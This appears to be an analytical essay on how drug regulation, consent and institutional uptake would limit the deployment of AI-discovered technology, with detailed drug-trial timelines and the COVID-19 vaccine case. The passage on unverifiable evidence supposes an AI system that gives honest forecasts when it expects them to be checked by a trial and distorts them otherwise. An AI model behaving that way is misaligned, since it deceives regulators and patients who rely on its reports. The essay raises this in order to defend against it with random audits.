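# Regulation, adoption and human consent as limits on deploying AI-discovered technology

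## What stands between a discovery and its use?

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, including research. People who expect such systems usually expect them to make many discoveries, such as new medicines, materials, reactor designs and crops. But a discovery changes little until somebody uses it, and in most fields other people have a say first. A drug regulator has to judge the evidence, voters may ban a technology, a patient may decline a treatment, and a hospital may take ten years to adopt it. These are social limits, which come from rules, refusals or habits and would vanish if everyone concerned agreed to go ahead. People disagree about whether social limits would set the pace at which superintelligent research became working technology or would give way under pressure. The answer matters for economic growth and for safety.

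### A faster program and a new protein

Some discoveries face almost no social limits on their use. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, Woolf (2026) described months of asking AI agents to speed up code in Rust, a programming language. The agents' code ran 2 to 20 times faster, depending on the kind of task, and beat the best existing libraries of ready-made code. Woolf published the prompts along with the benchmarks, so a reader could start repeating the work right away without anyone's permission.

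Companies can buy a similar service. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that searches for better algorithms, and Mitchell's *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (2026) reported that the agent became available to all of Google's cloud customers in July 2026. A customer supplies a working algorithm and a rule for scoring alternatives. The customer then tests the agent's candidates itself, and no outside authority reviews them.

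An algorithm that anyone is free to use may still not be worth using. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks speed records for classic computing problems, lists a method an AI agent found in 2026 for multiplying whole numbers. The older method takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, where n is the length of the numbers. The new one replaces log n with log n raised to the power 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For any number that a computer could store, the saving is far too small to measure.

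On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding (sticking to a chosen molecule) across five targets. Many medicines start from binding, but it is a long way from a treatment. Somebody still has to show that the protein is safe and effective in people, and a regulator has to agree before anyone may sell it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* puts the average path of a new medicine at roughly 10 to 15 years.

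Designing the molecule is already a quick part of developing a drug. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, says a design campaign needs broad expertise and days of running software, and tests how much of both an AI agent could supply. If the agent did the whole job in an hour, a patient waiting for the drug would gain a few days out of a decade or more. Better designs might fail less often in trials, which would be worth much more, but the drug would still need the trials and the permissions.

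### From invention to diffusion

Four terms describe the path from idea to everyday use. Invention is finding a new method. Innovation is turning that method into a usable product. Adoption is the decision by one person or organisation to use it, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society, with the changes in work and law that it requires. AI that is good at research speeds up invention directly and probably much of innovation, but adoption and diffusion depend on what people decide.

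Even in software these steps take time. Fourteen months passed between the announcement of AlphaEvolve and its general release, even though no regulator held it up. Adoption is quickest where one decision covers many users. *A summer of AI optimization* (Lemire, 2026) lists small libraries that sit inside much larger programs. One reads web addresses in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and another reads numbers in Chromium, the code underneath Google's Chrome browser. When the maintainers of such a program accept a faster version of a library, everyone who installs the next update gets it, mostly without noticing. In medicine, by contrast, each doctor has to prescribe a treatment and each patient has to agree to it.

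### Who has to agree

Social limits fall into four kinds, according to who has to say yes.

Approval regulation forbids selling or using a product until an authority has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to sell it. Medicines are the standard example.

Certification is a formal finding that a design or machine meets a set safety standard. Unlike approval, it requires the standard to exist already. That is not a great obstacle for another airliner of a familiar type, but for a machine unlike any before it, somebody must first write the standard, which can take longer than checking the machine against it.

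Consent may be public or individual. Public consent works through elections, legislatures, courts and protest, and a majority can keep a technology from people who want it. Individual consent lets people refuse a technology that the public has allowed. For example, a fully approved vaccine does not immunize anyone who refuses the injection.

Uptake by institutions is the least visible of the four, because often nobody has refused anything. A hospital, factory or ministry may be free to use a new tool but not start until the next budget is set, the staff have trained, and someone has rewritten the procedures designed for the old tool.

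A single technology can face all four. A driverless taxi may need a licence from the state and a certificate for its brakes, and then it needs a city that tolerates it and passengers willing to ride in it.

### Would the delay remain if everyone said yes?

Both social and physical limits can delay the use of a discovery. A physical limit is a delay that would remain even if everyone agreed to that use. Suppose every regulator, doctor and patient in the world consented today to a new protein against a slow disease. The queues and paperwork would disappear, but the disease would still take, say, five years to worsen in patients who did not get the protein. Until then, nobody could tell whether those who got it were doing any better.

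The test only works with a fixed goal. If the goal is just to get the protein into patients, even those five years are social, since everyone could agree to take it tomorrow without knowing whether it works. If the goal is a medicine that doctors have good reason to think works, the five years are physical, and only the waiting beyond them is social. The second goal makes more sense for a question about working technology, but it also makes it harder to sort physical delays from social ones. People disagree about how much evidence counts as good reason, and a regulator who insists on a second trial will say that the knowledge is worth the wait.

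Organisations raise a similar difficulty. A factory whose owners and workers all favour a new process still has to rebuild the production line and learn to run it. The years of argument beforehand are a social delay, and the rebuilding is a physical one. Learning doesn't fit neatly into either category, because willing people learn faster but still need time.

More intelligence can speed up experimental work more easily than it can speed up people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that progress will be fastest in subjects that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are costly or slow, as in drug development. Even there, the paper argues, an enormous supply of AI researchers could design each experiment much better and replace some experiments with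 simulation. It illustrates the human limit by comparing a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which technology changed at its usual pace but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Fixed delays, capacity limits and vetoes

A social limit can also take one of three forms, and the form matters more for long-run growth than who has to say yes. A fixed delay postpones every discovery by the same amount of time but does not reduce how many get through. A capacity limit caps how many discoveries people can test, review or absorb in a year. A veto keeps a technology out of use in some place for as long as the veto stands. One drug agency can impose all three by requiring a minimum comment period, having a limited number of assessors, and rejecting applications.

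If the stock of discoveries grows by a fraction g each year, and each discovery takes L years to come into use, then the discoveries in use today are those known L years ago. The ratio of known to used discoveries is (1 + g) to the power L. With a lag of 8 years and 3 per cent growth, the ratio is 1.03⁸, or about 1.27, so roughly a fifth of discoveries belong to the undeployed stock, meaning that somebody has made them but nobody uses them yet. If the stock of discoveries doubles every year, the ratio is 2⁸ = 256, and more than 99 per cent of discoveries are undeployed.

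The stock of technology in use would still double every year, because the known stock was doubling eight years earlier. People would see technology change very quickly, but they would be seeing the laboratory output of eight years before.

A capacity limit behaves differently. The table shows an invented case in which people know and use 100 discoveries at the start, and the number known then doubles every year. Each of the last three columns applies a single limit to all discoveries made after the start.

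| Year | Known | In use: 8-year fixed delay | In use: capacity of 100 a year | In use: veto on half of new discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100 | 500 | 850 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 100 | 900 | 12,850 |
| 12 | 409,600 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 204,850 |
| 16 | 6,553,600 | 25,600 | 1,700 | 3,276,850 |

For the first eight years the fixed delay looks like the worst of the three, since nothing new arrives. By year 12, use under the delay has overtaken use under the capacity limit, and it then pulls far ahead. Under the capacity limit, growth in use has fallen to about 6 per cent by year 16 and keeps falling. By the end of year 8, 24,700 discoveries are already waiting. Clearing them at 100 a year would take 247 years, so a discovery at the back of the queue is in much the same position as one under a veto.

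Counting discoveries overstates the damage, though, because they differ hugely in value and reviewers who could recognise the best ones would take those first. Reviewing capacity can also grow. If it grew by 20 per cent a year, because agencies hired people or let AI do the reading, use would eventually grow by about 20 per cent a year too. That is still far below a doubling, but it would be extraordinary by any historical standard. A great deal therefore depends on whether humans do the reviewing.

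The veto column shows that refusing half of all new discoveries leaves the growth rate almost unchanged. When discoveries double every year, this sets the world back about one year, compared with more than 23 years at 3 per cent growth. Broad refusals therefore do less aggregate harm when discovery is fast. That doesn't help someone who needed one of the refused discoveries, and ten thousand new fabrics don't make up for one malaria vaccine. A veto also applies only in a particular country or town, and people elsewhere may go ahead.

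### Can refusal stop a technology for good?

Refusals may not matter much in the very long run, according to a well-known argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His technological completion conjecture, stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He reasons that if nobody funds a line of research, progress in neighbouring fields will usually either open another route to the same capability or make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

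Lasting refusal bears on the condition that development continues, because it is one of the few ways development could stop while people able to continue it were still around. The refusal would have to be very widespread. A ban in one country leaves development running in others, and by Bostrom's reasoning the ban gets harder to maintain each year as the forbidden technology gets easier to make. Refusal to use a technology can also weaken the effort to develop it, since few investors will fund a technology they can never sell.

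If people refuse a single technology, the conjecture's condition that research continues is still met, but the conjecture itself could be false. Bostrom gives two ways that could be so. A capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research goes on. A permanent worldwide taboo would be an example of the second, provided that no other route led to the same capability.

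The conjecture has two gaps that matter more for the present question. First, it contains no dates, so it holds whether a capability arrives in ten years or a thousand. Second, it covers only obtaining capabilities, and Bostrom says plainly that obtaining one does not imply that anyone will use it. The conjecture could be completely satisfied in a world where people refused to use most of the capabilities they had.

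### The two positions

The same distinction applies to forecasts of rapid progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* judges it more likely than not that AI would bring a century of technological progress within a decade, even allowing for slow trials and experiments, because the overall rate is an average across fields and is not set by the slowest one. That forecast is mainly about development. If all of the new technology took a fixed eight years to go from development to use, and progress ran evenly, people at the end of the decade would be using only the first two years' output. This would be about twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace, with another eighty years' worth developed but not yet in use.

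One position is that social limits would keep technology in use changing over decades, as it did with electricity, even if superintelligence made discoveries much faster, because people and institutions take that long to accept and absorb new technology. Another is that these limits would hold in some fields and for some years, but that competition, unregulated uses and the value of the unused discoveries would lead people to avoid or repeal them. On this view, technology in use would follow the discoveries closely enough to transform the world within years.

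## How much of a new medicine's delay comes from the rules?

By recent averages, a new medicine takes about 15 years to get from a company's first funding to approval. The regulator's review takes a little over one of those years, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the remaining time goes on human trials, and regulators largely decide what a trial has to show, so how much of the delay comes from the rules depends on what takes up the time in trials.

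### From the laboratory to approval

Before any human trial, researchers choose a target (usually a protein involved in the disease), find a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in cells and animals. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies that each took a biologic, a medicine made by living cells, to approval. The median company began human trials 5.1 years after its first financing. The sample is small and the times varied very widely, with some companies already running trials before that financing. Most of this delay is physical, because researchers would still have to find the molecule even if everyone agreed to its use. AI can also shorten this stage more directly than any other.

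Next the company needs permission to test the drug in people. In the United States it applies to an ethics board and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that these two reviews partly repeat each other. In Australia an ethics committee does the scientific review, and for most early trials the company only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones. Each hospital also has to sign a contract and prepare its staff. These delays are almost entirely social, although reviewers do need time to read the safety data.

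Trials run in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), phase 1 takes several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 one to four years. But *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages for 2011 to 2020 of 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 for phase 2 and 3.3 for phase 3. Drugs seem to spend much of phases 1 and 2 between trials, while companies analyse results, raise money, try another dose or sign up hospitals. For example, researchers published the results of a 12-week phase 2 trial of rentosertib, a pill for a scarring lung disease, in June 2025, and the first patient in phase 3 took the drug 15 months later.

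That phase 3 trial also gives an idea of how long recruitment takes. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will each be treated for a year, and the trial registry lists the main results as due in October 2029, 37 months after the start. Most of the 25 months not taken up by treatment will presumably be spent finding patients, at a rate of about one per centre every three or four months. Generate Biomedicines started two trials of an asthma antibody in January 2026, with 786 people in each, and expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028. Recruitment time depends only partly on willingness to take part. A trial in a common illness could fill within weeks if every eligible patient volunteered and every hospital took part, but a trial in a rare disease would still have to wait for people to fall ill and be diagnosed.

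Treatment and follow-up are physical delays if the goal is a medicine doctors have good reason to trust. Their length depends on the disease. Psoriasis trials can measure clear skin after 16 weeks. According to Teslo, a typical phase 3 trial for osteoporosis, a disease of weakening bones, follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to break a bone.

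Finally, the regulator's review of the results took 1.3 years on average in the 2011 to 2020 figures. The FDA moves faster on drugs it considers important, with a target of about six months after it accepts the application.

| Step | Typical length | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | about 5 years | physical |
| Permission to start human trials | 30 days at the FDA | social |
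| Ethics review and hospital contracts | part of the trial phases | social |
| Recruitment | about 2 years for a large trial | mixed |
| Treatment and follow-up | 16 weeks to 5 years per trial | physical |
| Regulator's review | 6 months to 1.3 years | mostly social |

### What instant discovery would save

A new drug takes about 15.6 years, with 5.1 years of laboratory and animal work before trials, 9.2 years of trials and 1.3 years of review. The total is approximate because the figures come from different samples of drugs. If AI did all the work before trials instantly, it would remove about a third of the total, leaving 10.5 years, and the drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. If governments also abolished the review, 9.2 years would remain, and the drug would arrive 1.7 times as fast. In general, removing a fraction f of the total time makes the process 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

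Larger gains have to come from the trials. Treatment takes up about a third of the time in the rentosertib trial. If the same were true of all trial time, perfect cooperation by everybody could cut 9.2 years of trials to about 3.1. Applying that share to all trials is a guess, and it will be badly wrong for some diseases.

| What changes | Years left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6 | 1.0 |
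| Instant laboratory work | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Instant laboratory work and no review | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| No review, and trials cut to treatment and follow-up | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| All of these together | 3.1 | 5.1 |

Instant laboratory work and perfect cooperation would each less than double the speed of today's process, but together they would make it five times as fast. Perfect cooperation would make today's process 1.9 times as fast, but it would make a process that already had instant laboratory work 3.4 times as fast.

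On these assumptions, social delays make up 7.4 of the 15.6 years, or a little under half. That is probably too high, because some of the time outside treatment is spent on work that would be needed even if everyone agreed, such as manufacturing the drug and checking the data. The lower limit is the formal review, at 8 per cent.

Trial times vary widely around these averages. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found that infectious-disease medicines in Europe spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development. The fastest, two COVID-19 vaccines, took eight months. The slowest, an antibiotic whose makers had to change the manufacturing process several times, took more than 18 years. The FDA's ordinary programmes for promising drugs make much less difference. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated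 drugs* found that rare-disease drugs approved between 2020 and 2023 took 7.2 years with a fast-track or breakthrough designation and 8.2 years without one.

The speed-up also depends on the starting point. *Timelines of translational science* measured from the start of research on the underlying technology, often decades before any company had a candidate drug. The median time from then to a first approval was 36 years, of which human trials and review took about 8. A superintelligence that supplied both the basic science and the molecule could therefore make the whole process about 4.5 times as fast with every rule still in place. This figure is the more relevant one for patients whose diseases nobody yet understands.

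### Time per drug and number of drugs

If slow trials delay every drug by a fixed time, they need not reduce the number of new medicines that arrive each year. If 600 drugs start trials every year and one in ten succeeds, which is about the current rate, 60 a year will eventually be approved however long the trials take. Testing more drugs at once raises that number but doesn't get any single drug approved sooner.

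China has done this on a large scale. *Trends of Phase I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China* counted 57 phase 1 trials in 2011 and 601 in 2020. The count includes an extra registry starting in 2013, which may explain part of the early rise, but the number of trials still doubled between 2014 and 2020.

A higher success rate would help too. If AI raised it from one in ten to one in two, the same 600 drugs would yield 300 medicines a year. But many more of those drugs would then need a phase 3 trial, the kind that uses the most patients. By the FDA's figures, only about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 reach phase 3. If nearly all did, phase 3 would need about four times as many volunteers. Competition for patients can already be intense. The Chinese news outlet 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026) counts, as of late 2025, more than 100 projects worldwide targeting a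 single enzyme of the COVID-19 virus.

Long trials can also reduce the number of new drugs by discouraging investors. A patent keeps running during the trials, so a company with a slow trial has fewer years to sell the drug without competition. Teslo cites research comparing blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts early signs of benefit, with solid tumours, where it does so in only about half of approvals. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money. The same research estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23 per cent. Even a fixed delay in medicine can therefore slightly reduce the number of discoveries.

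### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

As of November 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks the protein TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and Takeda bought it. According to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker, 69 to 71 per cent of patients taking it in the two main phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. It cleared the skin completely in 35 per cent of patients, against 14 per cent for Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

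People who worked on zasocitinib disagree about whether AI discovered it, partly because the label is so broad. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, credited "AI assisted design" in an interview for Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*. Nimbus used software from Schrödinger, which describes the method as physics-based in Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*. The software calculated how tightly each of more than 13,000 compounds would bind to the drug's target protein. Peter Tummino, who heads research at Nimbus, told Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that the company combines such physics with AI and machine learning. But according to the AIAIAI.FYI tracker, he would not call zasocitinib, which dates from 2020, the "first AI-approved drug". LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), an essay from Nimbus, notes that the label covers both companies that build AI models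 and companies that use them to develop medicines.

Nimbus chose the target for zasocitinib in 2011 and had the compound in 2020. In between, it developed a first candidate, then dropped it after a rival's paper showed that a different site on the protein worked better. Schrödinger estimates that testing the 13,000 compounds by experiment would have taken more than five years. If the FDA approves the drug in March 2027, that will be about 16 years after Nimbus chose the target and about seven years after it discovered the compound. Instant discovery would have made the process 2.3 times as fast, while abolishing the FDA's priority review would have saved about six months.

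Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. According to the tracker's summary of the phase 2 paper by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. This is encouraging in a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But the trial had only 71 patients in all and lasted 12 weeks, so the result could easily shrink in phase 3. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts if all goes well, which would be around 2029 or 2030.

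Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get past an early trial. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1 but that the advantage might not last. This would make sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at working out what causes a disease, since phase 1 mainly tests the molecule and later phases test the theory behind it. Ding Sheng, a pharmacologist at Tsinghua University, says in 母 (2026), *AI制药能改变创新药“三个十定律”吗*, that AI produces molecules faster and faster but the failure rate in later stages has not come down, so more molecules mean more failures.

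### An approved drug and its missing three years

China has already approved a pill from Westlake University for mild and moderate COVID-19 that was developed with AI's help. Chinese reports call it the country's first original medicine of this kind. The university publicised the approval in September 2026, but the regulator had acted by 5 August, when 高 and 刘 (2026) reported the approval in *创历年新高，位居全国前列！杭州今年第5个1类创新药获批*.

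The researchers narrowed a library of 49 billion compounds to just over 100 by experiment. An AI model then chose nine to make and test, and six of them strongly blocked the virus's enzyme (刘, 2026, *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*). This spared the team from making and testing the other 90 or so. The team had its candidate within six months of starting work on the enzyme. It spent two more years trying to improve the molecule, while testing moved from cells to mice to people, but found nothing better.

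Counting from March 2020, when the Westlake team formed, the drug took about six years and four months to reach approval, compared with the usual ten years for a new drug. The Chinese press repeats a figure of three and a half years, but that covers only the time from discovery to completed trials. If that count also starts in March 2020, trials ended around September 2023, almost three years before approval. The total is still quick, though trials are also shorter for an infection that runs its course in days.

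Local paperwork can't explain much of the gap either. Officials in Hangzhou assigned the company its own adviser, checked documents in advance and promised to decide on production licences within seven working days. The company may have spent some of the time preparing the application and the factory, and some waiting for the national regulator. Declining urgency may also have mattered. In November 2023, about when the Westlake trials would have ended, CCFDIE's *Atilotrelvir Tablets/Ritonavir Tablets Approved with Conditions* (2023) announced that China had approved a rival COVID-19 pill under its emergency procedure. By then the emergency was largely over, so a later drug had less claim to special treatment.

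The Westlake approval is also conditional, meaning the regulator lets the company sell the drug before all the evidence is in. Under rules that China's drug regulator revised in April (国家药监局, 2026), makers of such drugs must run further studies to confirm the benefit, and a registration can expire before those studies are finished. Conditional approval shortens the wait for patients by moving some of the testing to after the launch.

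### Does a better drug get a faster trial?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass its trial, but researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results, and a better drug doesn't speed up any of those steps.

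Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example. Researchers can test drugs on rats whose ovaries have been removed, which lose bone much as women do after the menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7 per cent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage trials, because each trial takes years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Being able to predict which drugs will work has not been enough to attract much investment, and a very good AI model might not change that.

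This is a strong argument against expecting faster trials from a higher success rate alone. But a drug can also be better because it has a larger effect, and larger effects show up sooner. A trial that waits for fractures, with half the patients on the new drug, needs roughly 42/(ln h)² fractures, where h is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. That number gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance. The trial needs about 330 fractures if the drug prevents 30 per cent of them, but only 50 if it prevents 60 per cent. With 10,000 people in the trial and one in a hundred untreated patients having a fracture each year, it would take almost four years to detect the weaker drug's effect and about nine months to detect the stronger one's.

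In practice the gain would be smaller. Good osteoporosis drugs already exist, and if the comparison group takes one, a new drug has fewer fractures left to prevent. Bone also takes time to rebuild, however good the drug is.

Some evidence from cancer suggests that better-targeted drugs get through trials faster. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared drugs developed with a personalised strategy, for patients whose tumours have a particular feature, with other cancer drugs. The personalised drugs spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 for the others, a difference of almost three years. The FDA took about six months to review either kind, so the difference arose before companies applied for approval. The comparison can't show how much of it came from the drugs' larger effects, since companies may also have chosen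 easier cancers or persuaded the FDA to accept smaller trials. Still, it suggests that trial length depends at least partly on how good the drug is.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. By the standard sample-size formula, about ten patients per group would probably be enough to show that zasocitinib clears skin better than placebo, and about 80 per group would show that it beats Sotyktu. Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients. One reason to enrol so many is that serious side effects are rare. In Takeda's *Zasocitinib's Promising Phase 3 Psoriasis Results*, 3.0 per cent of patients on the drug had a serious medical problem within 16 weeks, compared with 1.5 per cent on an older pill and under 1 per cent on placebo. These counts include problems that the drug did not cause, and Takeda considers the safety profile favourable. But telling a true rate of 3.0 per cent from one of 1.5 per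 cent takes about 2,000 patients per group, however well the drug works.

Better drugs would shorten some trials, mainly those where researchers are waiting for a benefit to become visible. They would do little to speed up recruitment or the search for rare harms, unless regulators agreed to leave that search until after approval.

### Simulation, early signs and AI reviewers

AI might replace part of the trial instead of speeding it up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human institutions to limit the pace of AI's effects, but they criticise people who observe that trials are slow and go no further. They want to know what prevents testing by computer simulation and how regulators could change to allow it.

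Part of the delay comes from a lack of data. Teslo writes that most AI models for drug development learn from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to what happens in people. A model good enough to replace human trials would first need far more data from human trials. Because early trials are small and quick, Teslo wants many more of them and wants the United States to copy Australia's notification system. A superintelligence might learn more from the existing data than anyone has so far, but it would still lack any measurements that nobody had taken.

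A more modest change is to let trials stop at an early sign of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint. In osteoporosis, bone density scans could replace years of counting fractures. Getting bone density accepted took 12 years, and the obstacles were largely social. Teslo blames data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for work that would benefit competitors, and the regulator's slow, opaque procedure. AI could do much of the analysis, but it can't make companies share their data.

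It is less clear how much time surrogates save overall. The FDA's accelerated approval programme relies on them, and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that it saves about three years. Of the rare-disease drugs approved between 2020 and 2023, 47 had both a priority review and a fast-track or breakthrough designation. Yet the 19 of these that also had accelerated approval took 7.2 years, the same as the other 28.

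Regulators can use AI themselves. The FDA has given its staff a language model called Elsa, which helps them write and summarise reports, and in December 2025 it announced plans for AI agents that would support pre-approval reviews. Several of the officials behind this work have since left, including the commissioner. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority, but that it is unclear who is in charge of it.

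Even an instant review would shorten a new medicine's 15.6-year delay by only 1.3 years. Faster review would matter more if discovery sped up and the number of applications rose tenfold. Human reviewers would then have a growing backlog, and review would limit how many medicines could be approved each year instead of adding a fixed delay to each one. AI reviewers could prevent that if the agency trusted them.

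### Evidence that the regulator cannot check

If a company submitted a simulation of 10,000 patients from an AI system that understood biology far better than anyone at the agency, the staff could not follow the reasoning well enough to find a mistake. A simple program can check every line of a mathematical proof, however clever its author, but nobody has a program that can check the claim that a molecule won't harm the liver. The only decisive check is to give the drug to people and watch what happens, which is the step the simulation was supposed to replace.

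The agency could check the system's record by having it file a sealed forecast before each real trial, then comparing the forecast with the result. If n forecasts in a row contain no serious miss, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate on similar drugs is below about 3/n. With forecasts for as many phase 1 trials as China registered in 2020, that limit would be about half of 1 per cent. A regulator could therefore find out fairly quickly how well a system predicts short-term safety. But a forecast about the effects of taking a drug for five years takes five years to check, so the agency would have to wait years before it could trust long-range forecasts.

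A good forecasting record on familiar drugs is also weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and a superintelligence would probably design many drugs unlike any that came before. The agency could use a second AI system to check for errors, but if both systems had learned from the same data, they might make the same mistakes. The applicant's system might even forecast honestly when it expected a trial to follow and distort its forecasts when it did not.

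Random audits would help with that last problem. The agency could accept forecasts for most drugs and require full trials for some chosen at random, without saying in advance which. If it picked one in ten, only those drugs would face the old delay. But some harmful drugs would reach patients before an audit exposed the faulty forecasts, and the agency would be blamed. It might well prefer to keep requiring full trials for every drug, even if more people died waiting than would have died because of faulty forecasts.

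## Do approval rules loosen when governments want speed?

Approval rules do loosen when governments want speed, although governments have so far been more willing to drop procedure than evidence. In 2020 the United States authorised a COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, but it still required trials in tens of thousands of people. It has been speeding up reactor licensing since 2025, and in 2026 it started trying to speed up the first human trials of new drugs. The vaccine is the most useful case because it was designed in two days, so it comes close to showing what happens when discovery is instant and almost everyone in charge wants to hurry.

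### A vaccine designed in two days

The virus's sequence went online on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine, which instructs the body's cells to make a piece of the virus. They could work this fast because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and learning how to deliver mRNA. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were testing a similar vaccine in people by late April.

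| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna's design settled | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer start their large trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | 303 |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies to the FDA | 314 |
| 11 December | FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |
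| 18 December | FDA authorises Moderna's vaccine | 342 |

Both vaccines spent only about eight months in clinical development, mostly because the companies and the FDA overlapped steps they would normally take one after another. Moderna began injecting volunteers while studies were still testing whether the vaccine protected animals. Pfizer combined phases 2 and 3 into one trial. FDA staff read results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

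The companies also made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A company would normally wait for trial results before spending so much on production, but Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme launched in May 2020, took over most of the financial risk. It promised Moderna about $2.5 billion for development and the first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money, but the government agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if the FDA authorised its vaccine. The programme also backed AstraZeneca's vaccine, which never got US authorisation, and one from Sanofi and GSK, which the companies had to reformulate in December 2020. The government could accept that waste because each extra month of the pandemic cost far more.

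The legal standard was lower too. In a declared emergency, the FDA may authorise a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks, whereas ordinary approval requires stronger proof. Congress had created this power in 2004, so it didn't need to change the law in 2020.

### What the FDA refused to waive

The FDA asked vaccine makers for much more than the emergency law required. It wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases in a large trial with a placebo group. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000. In October 2020 the FDA also said that at least half of the volunteers should have been observed for two months after their last dose, because most serious vaccine reactions appear within about six weeks. The White House objected because this ruled out an authorisation before the November election, but the FDA published the requirement anyway.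 The companies supported the FDA, and nine had already pledged not to apply until a large trial showed that their vaccine was safe and effective.

The follow-up rule added little delay. Pfizer had its first result on 9 November and applied 11 days later, once it had the safety data. The FDA then took three weeks to authorise the vaccine, and Britain's regulator did so nine days before the FDA. If the FDA had authorised it on the day of the first result, Americans would have had the vaccine about a month sooner. That month mattered because by January about 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19. But doses and the capacity to give them were also short, and fewer than 3 million Americans had received a first dose by the end of December.

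The pandemic itself sped up the trials. Pfizer's final analysis was based on 170 cases of COVID-19. If the virus had spread a tenth as fast, collecting that many cases might have taken years. So 11 months is a poor guide to how quickly a willing government could test a drug for a rare or slow disease.

Challenge trials, a faster source of evidence, went unused. In these trials, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus instead of waiting for chance infections. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part, and some ethicists argued that the risk to healthy young adults was small enough to accept. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer fell seriously ill, and that results in the young might not hold for the old. Britain eventually ran a challenge study, but researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, when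 vaccination was well under way. The volunteers were unvaccinated because the aim was to study infection.

Challenge trials would probably have saved less time than their supporters hoped. The FDA wanted two months of safety data from a large trial, however good the evidence of protection was, and Pfizer had that data at about the same time as its evidence of protection. Authorisation could have come much earlier only if the FDA had also accepted less safety data, perhaps for old people at high risk. A challenge trial would have been far more valuable for a virus that was spreading slowly.

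### Lost trust and cancelled projects

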